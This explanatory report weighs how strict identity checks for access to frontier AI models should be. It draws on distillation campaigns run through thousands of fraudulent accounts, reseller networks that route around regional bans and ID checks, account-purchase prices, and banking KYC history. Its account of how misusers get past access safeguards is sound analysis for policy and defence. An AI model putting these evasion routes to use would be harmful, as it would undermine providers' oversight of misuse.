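# How Strict Should Identity Checks for Access to Frontier AI Models Be?

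## What do AI providers ask of new users, and what are the checks meant to prevent?

An identity check is how an AI provider finds out who a user is before giving them access to some or all of a model. Checks range from a code sent to the user's phone to a passport scan with a live photo of their face, company registration papers, or a review of their profession. Before 2025, an email address, a phone number and perhaps a payment card were enough for most purposes. Since then, the largest providers have added document checks for some users and some models. They want to keep out misusers, meaning people or groups who would use their access to cause serious harm or break the provider's rules.

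Frontier models are the most capable models available at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A check's strictness is how much proof it demands and how readily it leads to a refusal. Onboarding friction is the time, money, documents and privacy a user must give up before getting access, plus the uncertainty about whether they will be approved. Strictness and friction tend to rise together, but a clumsy upload form can add friction without making the check any stricter.

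### How people reach a frontier model

Providers usually run frontier models on computers they own or rent, and users send requests over the internet. Most people use a chat product such as ChatGPT or the Claude app. Developers use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests automatically, often thousands of them. Cloud companies and resellers also sell access to other firms' models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to customers on all of these routes, and to people who use Claude through someone else's product and may never have opened an Anthropic account. A check on one route doesn't cover the others unless the provider extends it or gets its partners to run their own.

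The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's files, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own or rented machines. No provider controls access to the model, so nobody can ask for a passport, close an account or recall copies already downloaded. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, therefore treats models on users' own hardware as a gap in what provider-side controls can cover.

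### The ladder of checks

Providers can ask for more or less proof, and the main options form a rough ladder from light to heavy.

| Check | What it establishes | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Email and phone | Somebody controls this inbox and this number | A few minutes, and a phone number tied to the account |
| Payment card or payment history | Somebody can pay, and a card issuer or bank probably knows them | Money, sometimes a waiting period, and exclusion for people without a card |
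| Government ID | A document exists in this name and the applicant has it to hand | Privacy, and exclusion for people whose papers don't qualify |
| Live selfie | The face at the camera matches the face on the document | A face scan, held by the provider or its contractor |
| Business records | A registered organization exists and the applicant may act for it | Paperwork, and exclusion for informal groups and hobbyists |
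| Professional vetting | The applicant has a job or project that would explain the request | Disclosure of one's work, and a wait for somebody's judgment |
| Nationality, location and ownership | Which state has a legal hold over the person or firm | For those on the wrong side of the line, access itself |

The order is only approximate, since a student with no spare cash can find a payment requirement harder to meet than a passport check. Google also uses payment history as a check. According to a June 2026 copy of its billing page at Tech Dev Notes (2026), a developer who links a billing account to the Gemini API can run up charges of $250. Raising that cap to $2,000 requires $100 in payments and a three-day wait after the first successful payment. The top tier, with caps from $20,000 to over $100,000, requires $1,000 in payments and a 30-day wait. These requirements tell Google little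 about who the developer is, but somebody who wants fifty high-volume accounts has to meet them for each account.

The selfie takes only a few seconds, but it deserves suspicion. Software turns the picture into a template of the face's geometry. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* pointed out that this template may count as biometric information under US state privacy laws. If it leaks, people can't change their faces the way they can change a password.

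An applicant can retake a blurred scan or find a missing certificate, but at the last level of checks, a firm whose majority owner disqualifies it has no better document to send. In June 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* described an even stricter step, a release in which the government approved customers one at a time.

Identity checks make users accountable, but they don't show what users intend to do. A passport shows a name, a birth date and a nationality, and someone planning an attack may have a valid one. However, a user who has shown a passport knows that the provider could give their name to the police, and a banned user can't immediately return with a new email address. This works only if the person on the document is the person using the account. Professional vetting comes closest to testing intent because applicants have to explain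 what they will use the access for, but the reviewer is still judging whether the explanation is plausible.

### What the providers ask, and since when

OpenAI introduced document checks for developers, called Verified Organization, in April 2025. Singh (2025), in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, reported that the company was considering making the status mandatory for API customers who wanted certain future models. Applicants had to show a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. OpenAI explained that "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies, as quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*. Some developers disliked the terms at once. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one complained that the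 90-day limit ignored people who administer several organizations, and asked in effect what would happen to the biometric data if OpenAI's verification partner went bankrupt or was hacked.

By October 2026 this had grown into two checks. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a customer may have to pass business verification, identity verification or both, depending on the product; advertisers need only business verification. For business verification, OpenAI may compare the applicant's details with official registration or tax records and screen for compliance risks. For identity verification, it requires a physical identity document and may also ask for a selfie. It accepts passports, driver's licenses, residence permits and employment authorization cards, but not scans, student cards or digital driver's licenses. The 90-day interval no longer appears on the page, and one person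 can verify only one account or organization. Applicants who fail keep their existing access, so the checks restrict only particular models and features.

Ordinary ChatGPT users face a different check, one on age. Since 20 January 2026, OpenAI has used signals such as hours of use and account age to estimate whether an account belongs to a minor. According to 凤凰网科技's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* (2026), a Chinese-language report, a user wrongly classified as a minor can lift the restrictions with a live selfie, an ID or both. The documents are the same as in an identity check, but the purpose is to protect children, so arguments about one check don't fully apply to the other.

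Anthropic began with the strictest measure, refusing service. It already did this in certain regions, and in September 2025 *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the refusal to organizations controlled from those regions, wherever they operate. This includes any firm more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region such as China.

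Anthropic began document checks for Claude users in April 2026. A user who is prompted to verify must show a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona Identities, an outside verification company, collects and holds the images. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* estimated that this would typically take less than five minutes. By August, the document no longer included that estimate, and it now asked anyone verifying for an organization to supply the organization's legal name, address and registration number as well as their own ID.

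It is harder to say which users are asked to verify their identity. Anthropic's help page mentioned access to "certain capabilities", routine integrity checks and other safety or compliance measures, which could cover almost anybody. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported a much narrower description from Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman in June. He said the checks concerned a small subset of users with flagged accounts and gave them a way to appeal instead of losing the account outright. The privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 doesn't make clear who will be checked. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* has a new entry for "Verification Data" and limits the change to the consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max), leaving business plans and the developer platform under separate terms. New users therefore can't tell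 whether to expect a check, which adds to the friction.

Anthropic introduced its identity checks before the export order of June 2026, by which the US government cut foreign users off from the company's newest models, so the order cannot be why the checks were introduced. Many accounts nevertheless link the two. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, for instance, suggested that Anthropic might want the checks in order to make those models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, available again. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) reported the order on 14 June, but the help page dates from 13 April. A side-by-side comparison that a user posted online, Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, shows that the page had barely changed by 21 June and that it referred to "legal obligations" from the start.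 A user's comparison is weaker evidence than an official archive, but the April wording also matches what TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* quoted when the checks were new. Anthropic may still have used the checks more widely because of the order.

A similar confusion arose in November, when Russian outlets mistook Anthropic's regional restrictions for a new ban on employees of Russian companies. Anthropic had announced its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) on 8 October, to take effect on 12 November, but the rule was already a year old, as Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explained. The rule depends on where users are and who controls their company, so citizenship alone should not determine access. It seems to be applied inconsistently, however. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location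 and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) found some users who said they had lost their accounts after verifying with a Chinese passport and others who had kept theirs.

For the Gemini API, Google relies mostly on lighter checks. *Request for Manual Review*, a September 2026 thread on its developer forum, lists the steps for a blocked free-tier user: confirming their age, verifying a phone number, turning on two-step verification and, if that fails, prepaying or attaching a billing account and giving up the free quota. Even with light checks, it can be unclear which one a user still has to complete. In that thread, Kirkbride got advice from Google's staff about billing and phone verification before working out that the age check was missing. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, ties access to the login systems that companies already use for their employees,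 so employers do much of the work of identifying individual users.

The newest rules cover intermediaries. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required review and approval for services that give users direct access to its models, such as routers, which send each request to one of several models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported that these partners must also meet safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. An app that only uses a model for its own features does not need this approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026).

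### The harms behind the checks

Providers have several kinds of misuser in mind, and an identity check suits some of them far better than others.

Identity checks are best suited to excluding barred parties, because those parties are barred for who they are. Anthropic argued in 2025 that firms under Chinese control can face legal orders to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer, and that such firms were reaching Claude through subsidiaries abroad. Registration and ownership records are direct evidence of who controls a firm. A personal passport is much weaker evidence, since an employee of a barred firm can be a citizen of any country.

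Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a competitor acquire some of the stronger model's abilities without paying for the research behind them. According to a January 2025 Bloomberg report cited by IT Brew, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people with suspected links to the Chinese developer DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Distillation requires many answers, and spreading the requests over many accounts makes them harder to notice. A rule of one account per document helps even if the provider never checks anyone's background, because each extra account requires another person's ID.

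Cyberattacks using AI models are hard to prevent because attackers and defenders both want to find flaws in software, and a security tester's request can look exactly like an attacker's. Providers have responded with trusted access schemes, which give vetted users capabilities withheld from everyone else. One example is OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. In *OpenAI 2026-05-07 announcement digest*, ice-ice-bear (2026) described the accompanying GPT-5.5-Cyber model as the first time OpenAI had split its access policy by subject, and expected law and medicine to follow.

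Biological misuse is the case where a single mistake could matter most. A model could guide someone through making or spreading a dangerous pathogen or toxin when they could not have done it alone. People who would try this are presumably very rare, they may have no record of any kind, and their early questions could pass for coursework. An ID check might deter some of them, but it would not distinguish them from other users.

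Much everyday abuse is less dramatic. Anthropic reported in its October 2026 announcement that state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Some of those operators could presumably have produced flawless business records.

### How a check goes wrong

Suppose 1,000 people apply for access to a model, and 10 of them would misuse it.

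Of the 990 legitimate applicants, 40 give up before finishing (abandonment) because they have no passport to hand or don't want to photograph their face. The provider refuses another 20 (false rejections) because of worn documents or mismatched names. The other 930 get in. Of the 10 misusers, 4 pass (false acceptances), perhaps with their own genuine papers, and the provider stops the other 6.

Three of those 6 then buy a resold account or download an open-weight model and do what they had planned. Blocked abuse that reappears through another provider, method or place is called displacement. The displacement share is the fraction of blocked harm that happens anyway by another route. If all the misusers would have done equal harm, the share here is 3 out of 6, or 0.5. A share of 0 would mean that the check prevented all the harm it blocked, and a share of 1 that it prevented none of it, even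 if the provider had fewer misusers among its own customers.

So the check shut out 60 legitimate users and prevented the harm of 3 misusers, a ratio of 20 to 1. That would be well worth it if the 3 were preparing a pandemic, but not if they were writing spam. The provider refused only about 2% of the legitimate users who finished the check and 60% of the misusers, yet 20 of the 26 people it refused were legitimate. When misusers are rare, even a fairly accurate check will mostly refuse legitimate users. The other 40 legitimate users gave up, so a provider that counts only refusals will underestimate how many people the check shuts out.

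Tightening the check would probably lower the 4 false acceptances and raise the 20 and the 40. A better check, such as one that reads worn documents more reliably, could reduce both kinds of mistake, but with any given technology the provider has to choose which kind it would rather make.

### Why banking is the usual comparison

For decades, banks have had to decide how strictly to check their customers. Their know-your-customer (KYC) checks verify who a customer is and assess the risk they pose, mainly to prevent money laundering. When OpenAI's check appeared, Sean McHale of the consultancy West Monroe compared it in IT Brew to the KYC rules for cryptocurrency. Ansari cites an earlier proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that the US government require KYC from companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI development. The comparison with banking is appealing because banks and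 AI providers both have to find a few dangerous customers among many honest ones, relying mostly on documents. Banking also has a much longer record of results to study, since AI access checks are less than two years old.

The comparison with banks is poor in some respects, though. A payment has an amount, a sender and a recipient, so investigators can trace it and sometimes freeze it. AI providers sell a general tool, whose answers leave no such trail once a user has copied them, and nobody can freeze them. But a provider can often examine the request itself, while a bank has to guess what a payment was for. That is an argument for AI providers to put more of their effort into monitoring use, and less into checking new users, than a bank would.

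The law also treats banks and AI companies differently. In most countries banks must report suspicious transactions to a public authority, which can combine reports from many banks and pass them to the police, so what a bank learns from its KYC checks can be used outside the bank. AI companies have largely written their own rules on whom to check and how to respond to suspicions. When one of them closes an account, its rivals may learn nothing about the person who held it.

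Scale also makes identity checks harder. Egan and Heim considered customers who rent large amounts of computing power for long training jobs, and Ansari notes that such customers are few and easy to identify. Requests to a finished model are small, constant and often written by software. The verified customer may be an app with a million users, and OpenAI's rule for intermediaries leaves most such apps outside the approval requirement. The provider then has complete identity records for the company that built the app but may still not know who sent a request.

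## How well do identity checks keep misusers out?

Most of the public evidence comes from misusers whom a provider caught after they had passed the checks. Incident reports leave out people who gave up when asked for a passport, which can make checks look less effective than they are. They also leave out misusers nobody has caught, which can make checks look more effective. The reports provide more evidence about some kinds of check than others, because a check can work on a misuser in at least four ways.

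### What a check can do to a misuser

A verified name lets a provider refuse applicants it already knows are a problem, such as banned users or firms with barred owners. This works only if the name is on a list the provider checks and the applicant gives that name. Anthropic may check names against such lists, but the failures it explains to users are clerical, such as blurry photos, expired documents and wrong registration numbers.

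Limiting each person to one account doesn't require a list of people to block, and it hinders anyone who needs many accounts, such as a spammer or a reseller. It does nothing to stop someone who needs only one conversation, so it helps little against biological misuse.

A verified identity can also help investigators trace abuse afterwards. Anthropic can access the records that its contractor Persona holds, and may have to disclose them under valid legal process. That should worry misusers who verified with their own identity documents and live where the police would act. If a misuser paid somebody else to verify, the records show that person's identity instead.

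Checks also make each new account harder to open. If every account requires a different identity document and a different face, a banned misuser must find both to open another.

The table shows how much each effect should matter for three kinds of misuser. These estimates are based on reasoning about what each kind needs and can afford, and the effects are hard to measure separately.

| Effect of the check | Casual misuser | Criminal group | State-backed or corporate operation |
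|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses known bad actors | Weak, since most have no record | Moderate, if members reuse a banned name | Strong against a barred firm applying openly, weak against a front |
| One account per person | Weak, since one is usually enough | Strong against spam and resale | Moderate, since it can recruit people |
| Makes abuse traceable | Strong, since they probably use their own papers | Moderate, since they can borrow identities | Weak as a deterrent, some help in working out who did it |
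| Raises the cost of an account | Strong for anyone acting on a whim | Moderate, since it eats into profit | Weak against a large budget |

### The February 2026 distillation campaigns

The best-documented case of misuse through false accounts is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000.

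The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a keen programmer could reach in a few weeks, so a single account may not have looked unusual. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent very similar prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow abilities.

The developers got access from commercial resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, and opened a new account whenever Anthropic banned an old one. Anthropic didn't state how many of these accounts were among the 24,000, so the two counts may overlap.

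Anthropic's bans on China and on Chinese-controlled firms were already in force when these accounts were opened, but its document checks began only in April 2026, two months after the report. Some special programs evidently had checks already, because Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most. It didn't describe the old or new checks, or say how many of the 24,000 accounts came through each route. The case shows that a regional ban alone doesn't keep misusers out, but it is not a test of passport checks.

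Anthropic also did not publish the number of fraudulent applications it had refused, so readers can't tell whether the 24,000 accounts that got through were a small or large share of the attempts. It has an interest in how the findings are received, since it used the same report to argue for export controls on chips. Its account counts are probably reliable, because it can see its own systems, but outsiders can't check how it linked the accounts to particular companies.

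A second campaign soon followed. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic had told US senators about another 25,000 fake accounts. Uren (2026) writes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that their operators, whom Anthropic linked to Alibaba, generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If all the accounts were active for those 45 days, each averaged about 26 exchanges a day.

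The campaign took place after Anthropic had tightened its special programs and while it was introducing document checks. Anthropic asked for documents only in "a few use cases", and some of the accounts may have been older than the checks, so the campaign doesn't show that the checks failed. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the 25,000 accounts were ever asked for ID. The campaign is good evidence that checking only some users leaves the others ample opportunity for misuse, but it tells us little about the effect of checking everyone.

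In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) made similar accusations against the same three developers, as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory dated the activity back to at least late 2024 and said it also targeted OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models. It added that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5. That model was still among Anthropic's newest in June 2026, so at least some of this extraction probably happened after the document checks began.

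NSA, CISA and FBI also found that the companies had bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, despite the rule of one account per person. Even a perfect check at sign-up doesn't show how many people will later use the account. The three actions the agencies wanted AI companies to take immediately all apply after sign-up: watching for suspicious use, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing information with other companies. The warning signs they listed include new accounts that go straight to maximum usage.

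### The market in resold access

Resellers are the main reason a check on the account holder can miss the actual user. They hold accounts in permitted countries, take requests from customers elsewhere and pass them on to the model. The advisory calls these relay services "transfer stations". *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes sellers in Beijing who advertise openly and take payment in yuan. An occupant of an ordinary office building there told The Information that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants were in this business (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

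*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that the biggest reseller of Claude API access on Chinese shopping platforms had completed more than 50,000 transactions. Another reseller listed a "ban cost" alongside its standard operating expenses.

Most of the customers are probably not misusers in any serious sense. Uren mentions professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked at papers from two large AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that used commercial models through an API, 21 of them through an unofficial reseller. It then traced the same services further and found 187 papers that had used 17 resellers. Most of these papers came from institutions in places such as China, where providers restrict access.

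The network's harmless customers fund it and make its harmful customers harder to detect. CNAS explains that a distiller's requests are hard to pick out when the same accounts also carry ordinary coding and translation requests. A rule that shuts out a whole country therefore creates steady demand for a service that misusers can also buy.

Resellers also charge 70 to 90 percent less than the official prices, Uren reports. They can charge so little partly because they collect free sign-up credits in bulk and split one subscription among several customers. Some also sell logs of their customers' conversations to AI developers, who can train on them. Identity checks could hurt the free-credit part of the business, because a credit worth a few dollars isn't worth claiming if it takes a new passport.

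The best evidence on what a verified account costs comes from advertisements. The Russian-language report *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) cites a Hong Kong outlet's finding that sellers were offering Claude accounts registered to Indonesian residents for 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $340), depending on the subscription plan. Only part of that price therefore pays for the identity. A viral story about a seller who toured Indonesian villages to recruit people remains unconfirmed.

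At $50 each, 25,000 accounts would cost $1.25 million, or about four cents for each of the 28.8 million exchanges in the spring campaign. A company the size of Alibaba would hardly notice that expense. A spammer who wanted 100 accounts would need $5,000 before sending any messages, and might well look for something cheaper.

How long accounts survive matters as much as their price. Suppose a network keeps 20,000 accounts running at $50 each. If accounts last ten weeks on average, the operator replaces 2,000 a week for $100,000. If the provider bans them after one week on average, the operator pays $1 million a week. Without an ID requirement, an account might cost $2 (an invented figure), and the same bans would cost the operator only $40,000 a week. Sign-up checks raise the price of each account and later monitoring raises the number the operator must buy, so their effects multiply. The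 Indonesian accounts came with no guarantee against later bans, so the buyers carried that risk.

Resellers' customers may also get a different model from the one they paid for. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from obscure factual questions that a given model answers the same way every time, even when it is wrong. Other models agree with those answers less often, so the test can detect when a reseller substitutes a cheaper model. In trials with known models, it caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money or effort and raised no false alarms in 16 cases where the model was genuine.

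They then tested 28 endpoints, each a particular model sold by a particular reseller, across six platforms. Seven gave answers inconsistent with the advertised model. Six of the seven were sold as Claude, and two of those six were close to the test's threshold. Where resellers offered Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, the test flagged the lower-priced version on five of seven platforms and the higher-priced version on only one. Secret substitution would fit this pattern, though a flag doesn't establish the cause. In an earlier audit by Zhang and colleagues, 11 of 24 endpoints at three resellers failed a similar test. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers.

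A misuser who has to buy from a reseller may therefore end up with a weaker model, a benefit of strict checks that providers would miss if they counted only blocked accounts. This benefit is unreliable, because Fang and colleagues found no significant inconsistency in 21 of the 28 endpoints, including 5 of the 11 sold as Claude. A misuser who needs the genuine model can also run a test of this kind for less than a dollar.

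### Would an ID check have stopped the published cases?

Four cases differ enough to be worth taking separately.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued over a group it calls Storm-2139, which, according to CNAS, resold stolen credentials for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Buyers used them to make nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. An ID check at sign-up would not have slowed this, because the thieves used accounts that real customers had opened. It would also have been little help in tracing the thieves, since the records would have led to those customers. Better protection of customers' credentials would have done more to prevent the misuse. Stricter checks might even encourage this kind of theft by making verified accounts more valuable.

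Moonshot's distillation campaign needed only hundreds of accounts, according to Anthropic, across several account types and access routes. That is more than 3,400 exchanges per account. Even at the top Indonesian price, 500 verified accounts would cost about $170,000. An ID check on every route would have slowed Moonshot a little but probably not stopped it. Anthropic did not need ID documents to trace the campaign, because it could match technical data attached to the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In DeepSeek's case, it used the same kind of data to trace requests to individual researchers.

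An ID check would have mattered most against the reseller network with 20,000 accounts. Its operators would have needed 20,000 documents with matching faces, and more after every round of bans. They might have shrunk the network or shared each account among more customers, which would have made the accounts easier to spot. The check would have slowed the network considerably, at least on the routes it covered. But Anthropic found that these networks also use other companies' cloud platforms. According to CNAS, Amazon promises its cloud customers that it won't share their prompts and answers with model developers, so Anthropic may see little of what happens there.

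The propaganda offices and state media outlets that Anthropic described in October 2026 needed far fewer accounts to run their fake news sites. A business check would stop an office that applied under its own name from an unsupported country, but not one in a supported country or one that used an employee's personal account. If an office did use a personal account, the employee's name could help investigators later.

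An ID check would probably have stopped none of the four cases. It would have slowed one substantially and one slightly, and helped to trace perhaps one. Four cases are too few for a percentage, and they lean toward organized groups, because a provider is more likely to publish a report on a foreign company's campaign than on one person who lost an account after a foolish attempt at misuse. The sample therefore leaves out casual misusers, whom checks should affect most.

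### The case for a gate that people can get around

Defenders of identity checks can accept that determined misusers will get past them and still argue that they are worth having because they stop people with less skill or fewer resources. A bicycle lock is useful for a similar reason, since most thieves don't carry an angle grinder.

Some evidence suggests that most identity fraud is crude. Persona analyzed more than 27 million selfies it rejected for signs of fraud in the first half of 2026, and Antipov reports that 76.5% of the attempts involved no AI-generated images. In most of them, someone held a fake picture or another imitation up to the camera. People on Chinese-language forums complain about the quality of AI-made documents and warn that the sites selling them may steal customers' photos. An amateur seeking a false identity therefore has a fair chance of failing or being defrauded.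 However, Persona sells identity checks, and its customers come from many industries. Its figures also cover only the fraud it caught, and the fakes that succeeded could be entirely different.

The other argument for identity checks is that they expose networks of accounts. A reseller needs documents, payment cards and phone numbers, and any that it uses twice link two accounts. Anthropic spotted DeepSeek's accounts partly through shared payment methods, and a repeated face would be at least as useful a clue. In September, Persona introduced a way to re-examine suspicious verifications. If one account turns out to be false, a provider could look for others that share its traits and ban them all together. It isn't known whether Anthropic uses this, but some Chinese users report losing their accounts after verifying their identity.

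Uren doubts that identity checks will matter much in China. Resellers there already deal with phone checks, card requirements and live face scans, and he expects them to adapt to anything short of an outright ban because the trade is so lucrative. The record since February supports his view when demand is organized and nationwide. His argument is weaker for a lone misuser elsewhere, who has no reseller nearby and may not be motivated enough to look for one, though that person could turn to an open-weight model instead.

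Providers could use data they already have to test defenders' claim that identity checks keep misusers out. When Anthropic asks the holder of a flagged account for ID, it can see whether they complete the check or abandon the account, and how the account behaved beforehand. The checks are working if the accounts with the worst records mostly disappear and their patterns of use don't return under new names. If those users mostly verify and carry on, or soon return under another identity, the checks inconvenience everyone else for very little benefit.

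## Whom have strict checks in banking excluded, and what did they achieve?

Banks have checked their customers for long enough that there is evidence of who lost out. In *The Weight of Compliance*, Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume trace the American rules to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Congress expanded the rules after the attacks of September 2001 and required banks to run customer identification programs. Since 1989 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, has set standards against money laundering that countries around the world write into their own laws.

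Surveys that ask people why they have no bank account cover much of the world, but they rely on what people believe would have happened if they had applied. Researchers can estimate a rule's effect by comparing places where it had a large impact with similar places where it had little, but these causal studies usually cover only one country and one change in the rules.

### How a document rule leaves people without an account

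Suppose a bank asks every applicant for an official ID and proof of address, such as a utility bill. Someone with no ID is refused. Someone who rents a room from a relative may have an ID but no bill. Another applicant has both documents but lives hours from the nearest branch, and when the clerk asks for a more recent bill, they never come back. The bank may record the first two as refusals and have no record of the third.

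Small losses at each step add up. If each of these three requirements stops one in ten of the applicants who reach it (an invented rate), only about 73 in 100 end up with an account.

The World Bank's *The Global Findex 2025* (2025), an international survey of adults, found that ID ownership is nearly universal in every region except Sub-Saharan Africa. Average rates there exceed 70% for both women and men in all four subregions, but eight countries have low rates, and five of those have large gender gaps. The most common barriers to getting an ID are the cost and the travel required. People without one have trouble buying SIM cards, getting medical care and applying for jobs. Where buying a SIM card requires an ID, even an AI provider's phone check depends on having one.

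According to the World Bank's *Number of Adults Using Accounts to Save Rises at Fastest Clip* (2025), the survey found that 1.3 billion adults have no financial account. More than 650 million of them live in eight countries: Bangladesh, China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and Pakistan. Lack of money is the main barrier for most adults without accounts, so identity checks do not explain the whole figure. LHoFT's *Global Findex Database 2025*, a summary from a financial technology center in Luxembourg, lists missing documents, fees and distance among the other barriers. In India, the most common reason for not having an account is that a family member already has one.

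Even the exact share who blame missing documents could overstate or understate how many people the rules exclude. Suppose one in five of the 1.3 billion, or 260 million people, blamed missing documents, and three-quarters of them also had no money to put in an account (both shares are invented). Dropping the document rule would then bring in at most 65 million. The survey could also understate the number excluded, because people who have never had enough money to approach a bank may not know that it would have rejected their documents.

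The share of adults with an account rose from 51% in 2011 to 79% in 2024, even as the rules against money laundering became more demanding. Ownership might have grown faster under lighter rules, but strict ones did not prevent rapid growth. Part of the explanation may be that people had stronger reasons to sign up. Depending on the region, between one-third and two-thirds of adults with a bank account opened their first one to receive wages or a government payment. Someone whose salary depends on an account will make a second trip to the branch. Similarly, a developer whose employer needs an AI model might complete checks that a curious student would abandon. India, where 90% of adults now have an account, also made the checks cheaper by running them electronically.

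About 900 million of the adults without a financial account own a mobile phone, and 530 million have a smartphone. Many of those with smartphones could presumably open a chatbot today, but they would struggle with a check that required a payment card or a billing history. Since most people outside Sub-Saharan Africa have official ID, a payment requirement may exclude more of them than an ID requirement would. However, AI providers accept only certain documents, which narrows the difference.

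### Why banks drop whole groups

Besides rejecting individual applicants, as in the example above, banks refuse or drop entire groups of customers, including people with perfect documents. This practice is known as de-risking.

A bank can reach that decision with simple arithmetic, as an invented example shows. Suppose it serves 1,000 small money-transfer businesses and earns $2,000 a year from each, or $2 million in total. It believes there is a 1% chance each year that one of them will lead to a $500 million fine, an expected cost of $5 million. Investigating every business properly would cost $3,000 each, or $3 million. If the bank keeps them all without investigating, it expects to lose $3 million a year. If it investigates them all, it loses $1 million even if that removes every risk of a fine. If it drops them all, it loses nothing. The bank might therefore close all 1,000 accounts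 while believing that nearly all the owners are honest.

Regulators have encouraged banks to drop customers without quite intending to. Sharman (2025), in *The Sixth Bahamas Conference on Financial Crime*, explains that they told banks to cut ties only after assessing the risk, but also that keeping clients who were too risky would bring fines. Banks resolved the conflict by cutting off whole classes of customers, such as money-transfer firms. The fines could be large. In December 2012, the British bank HSBC agreed to pay US authorities $1.9 billion, equal to 8.7% of its pre-tax profit the year before. A month earlier, First Bank of Delaware had lost its charter over its failures. According to US Government Accountability Office reports that Ağca and colleagues cite, many banks named fines and tougher enforcement as reasons for scaling back near the Mexican border. Those are the banks' own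 explanations, and a bank might well blame the regulator when it closes a branch for being unprofitable.

Monitoring costs can have the same effect without any fine. In *Beyond Integrity*, a 2026 commentary for the British security think tank RUSI, Michael Shearer argues that the duty to continually monitor customers has made many innocent customers unprofitable to keep, particularly those with unconventional profiles.

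Peter Reuter, a criminologist at the University of Maryland, gives two hypothetical examples in Maryland Today's *Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*. In one, a Russian student at an American university receives money from home, and the bank closes the account to save itself trouble. In the other, a Somali refugee wants to support relatives, and the bank refuses the transfer because it can't rule out that the money will reach terrorists. Both customers could prove who they are, but the bank turns them away because of their connection to a country, as AI providers do when they restrict access by region.

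Whole countries can face similar treatment. In 2021 the FATF put South Sudan on its "grey list" of countries with inadequate controls. According to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), the country has since struggled to secure international finance and has received less development aid. Bullough, in *Systemic rot, the launderers at ‘Buckingham Palace’ & zombie trusts*, finds it absurd to think that anyone would launder significant sums through a state with barely a functioning government. He contrasts South Sudan with Monzo, a British online bank that accepted customers who gave their addresses as Buckingham Palace and 10 Downing Street. Monzo paid a £21 million fine, but Bullough sees no chance that the FATF will grey-list Britain. He is a campaigning writer, and the comparison is a little unfair because the British regulator did catch and punish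 the bank. Still, it illustrates how a list of risky countries can reflect political weight as well as risk.

Sharman also describes conference papers that found more deliberate exclusion, in which governments in both democracies and authoritarian states used anti-laundering laws against political opponents and civil society groups.

A bank that closes an account by mistake can also keep the customer out of other banks. Maryland Today describes Alida, a retiree and victim of identity theft whose bank closed her account after a suspicious $10,000 check appeared in it. She couldn't receive her Social Security payments without the account, no other bank in Maryland would accept her, and she had to borrow from her daughters for a month. After a 16-month dispute, a lawyer persuaded the bank to withdraw its report and remove her name from the records of two agencies that track fraud, but the bank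 never explained its actions.

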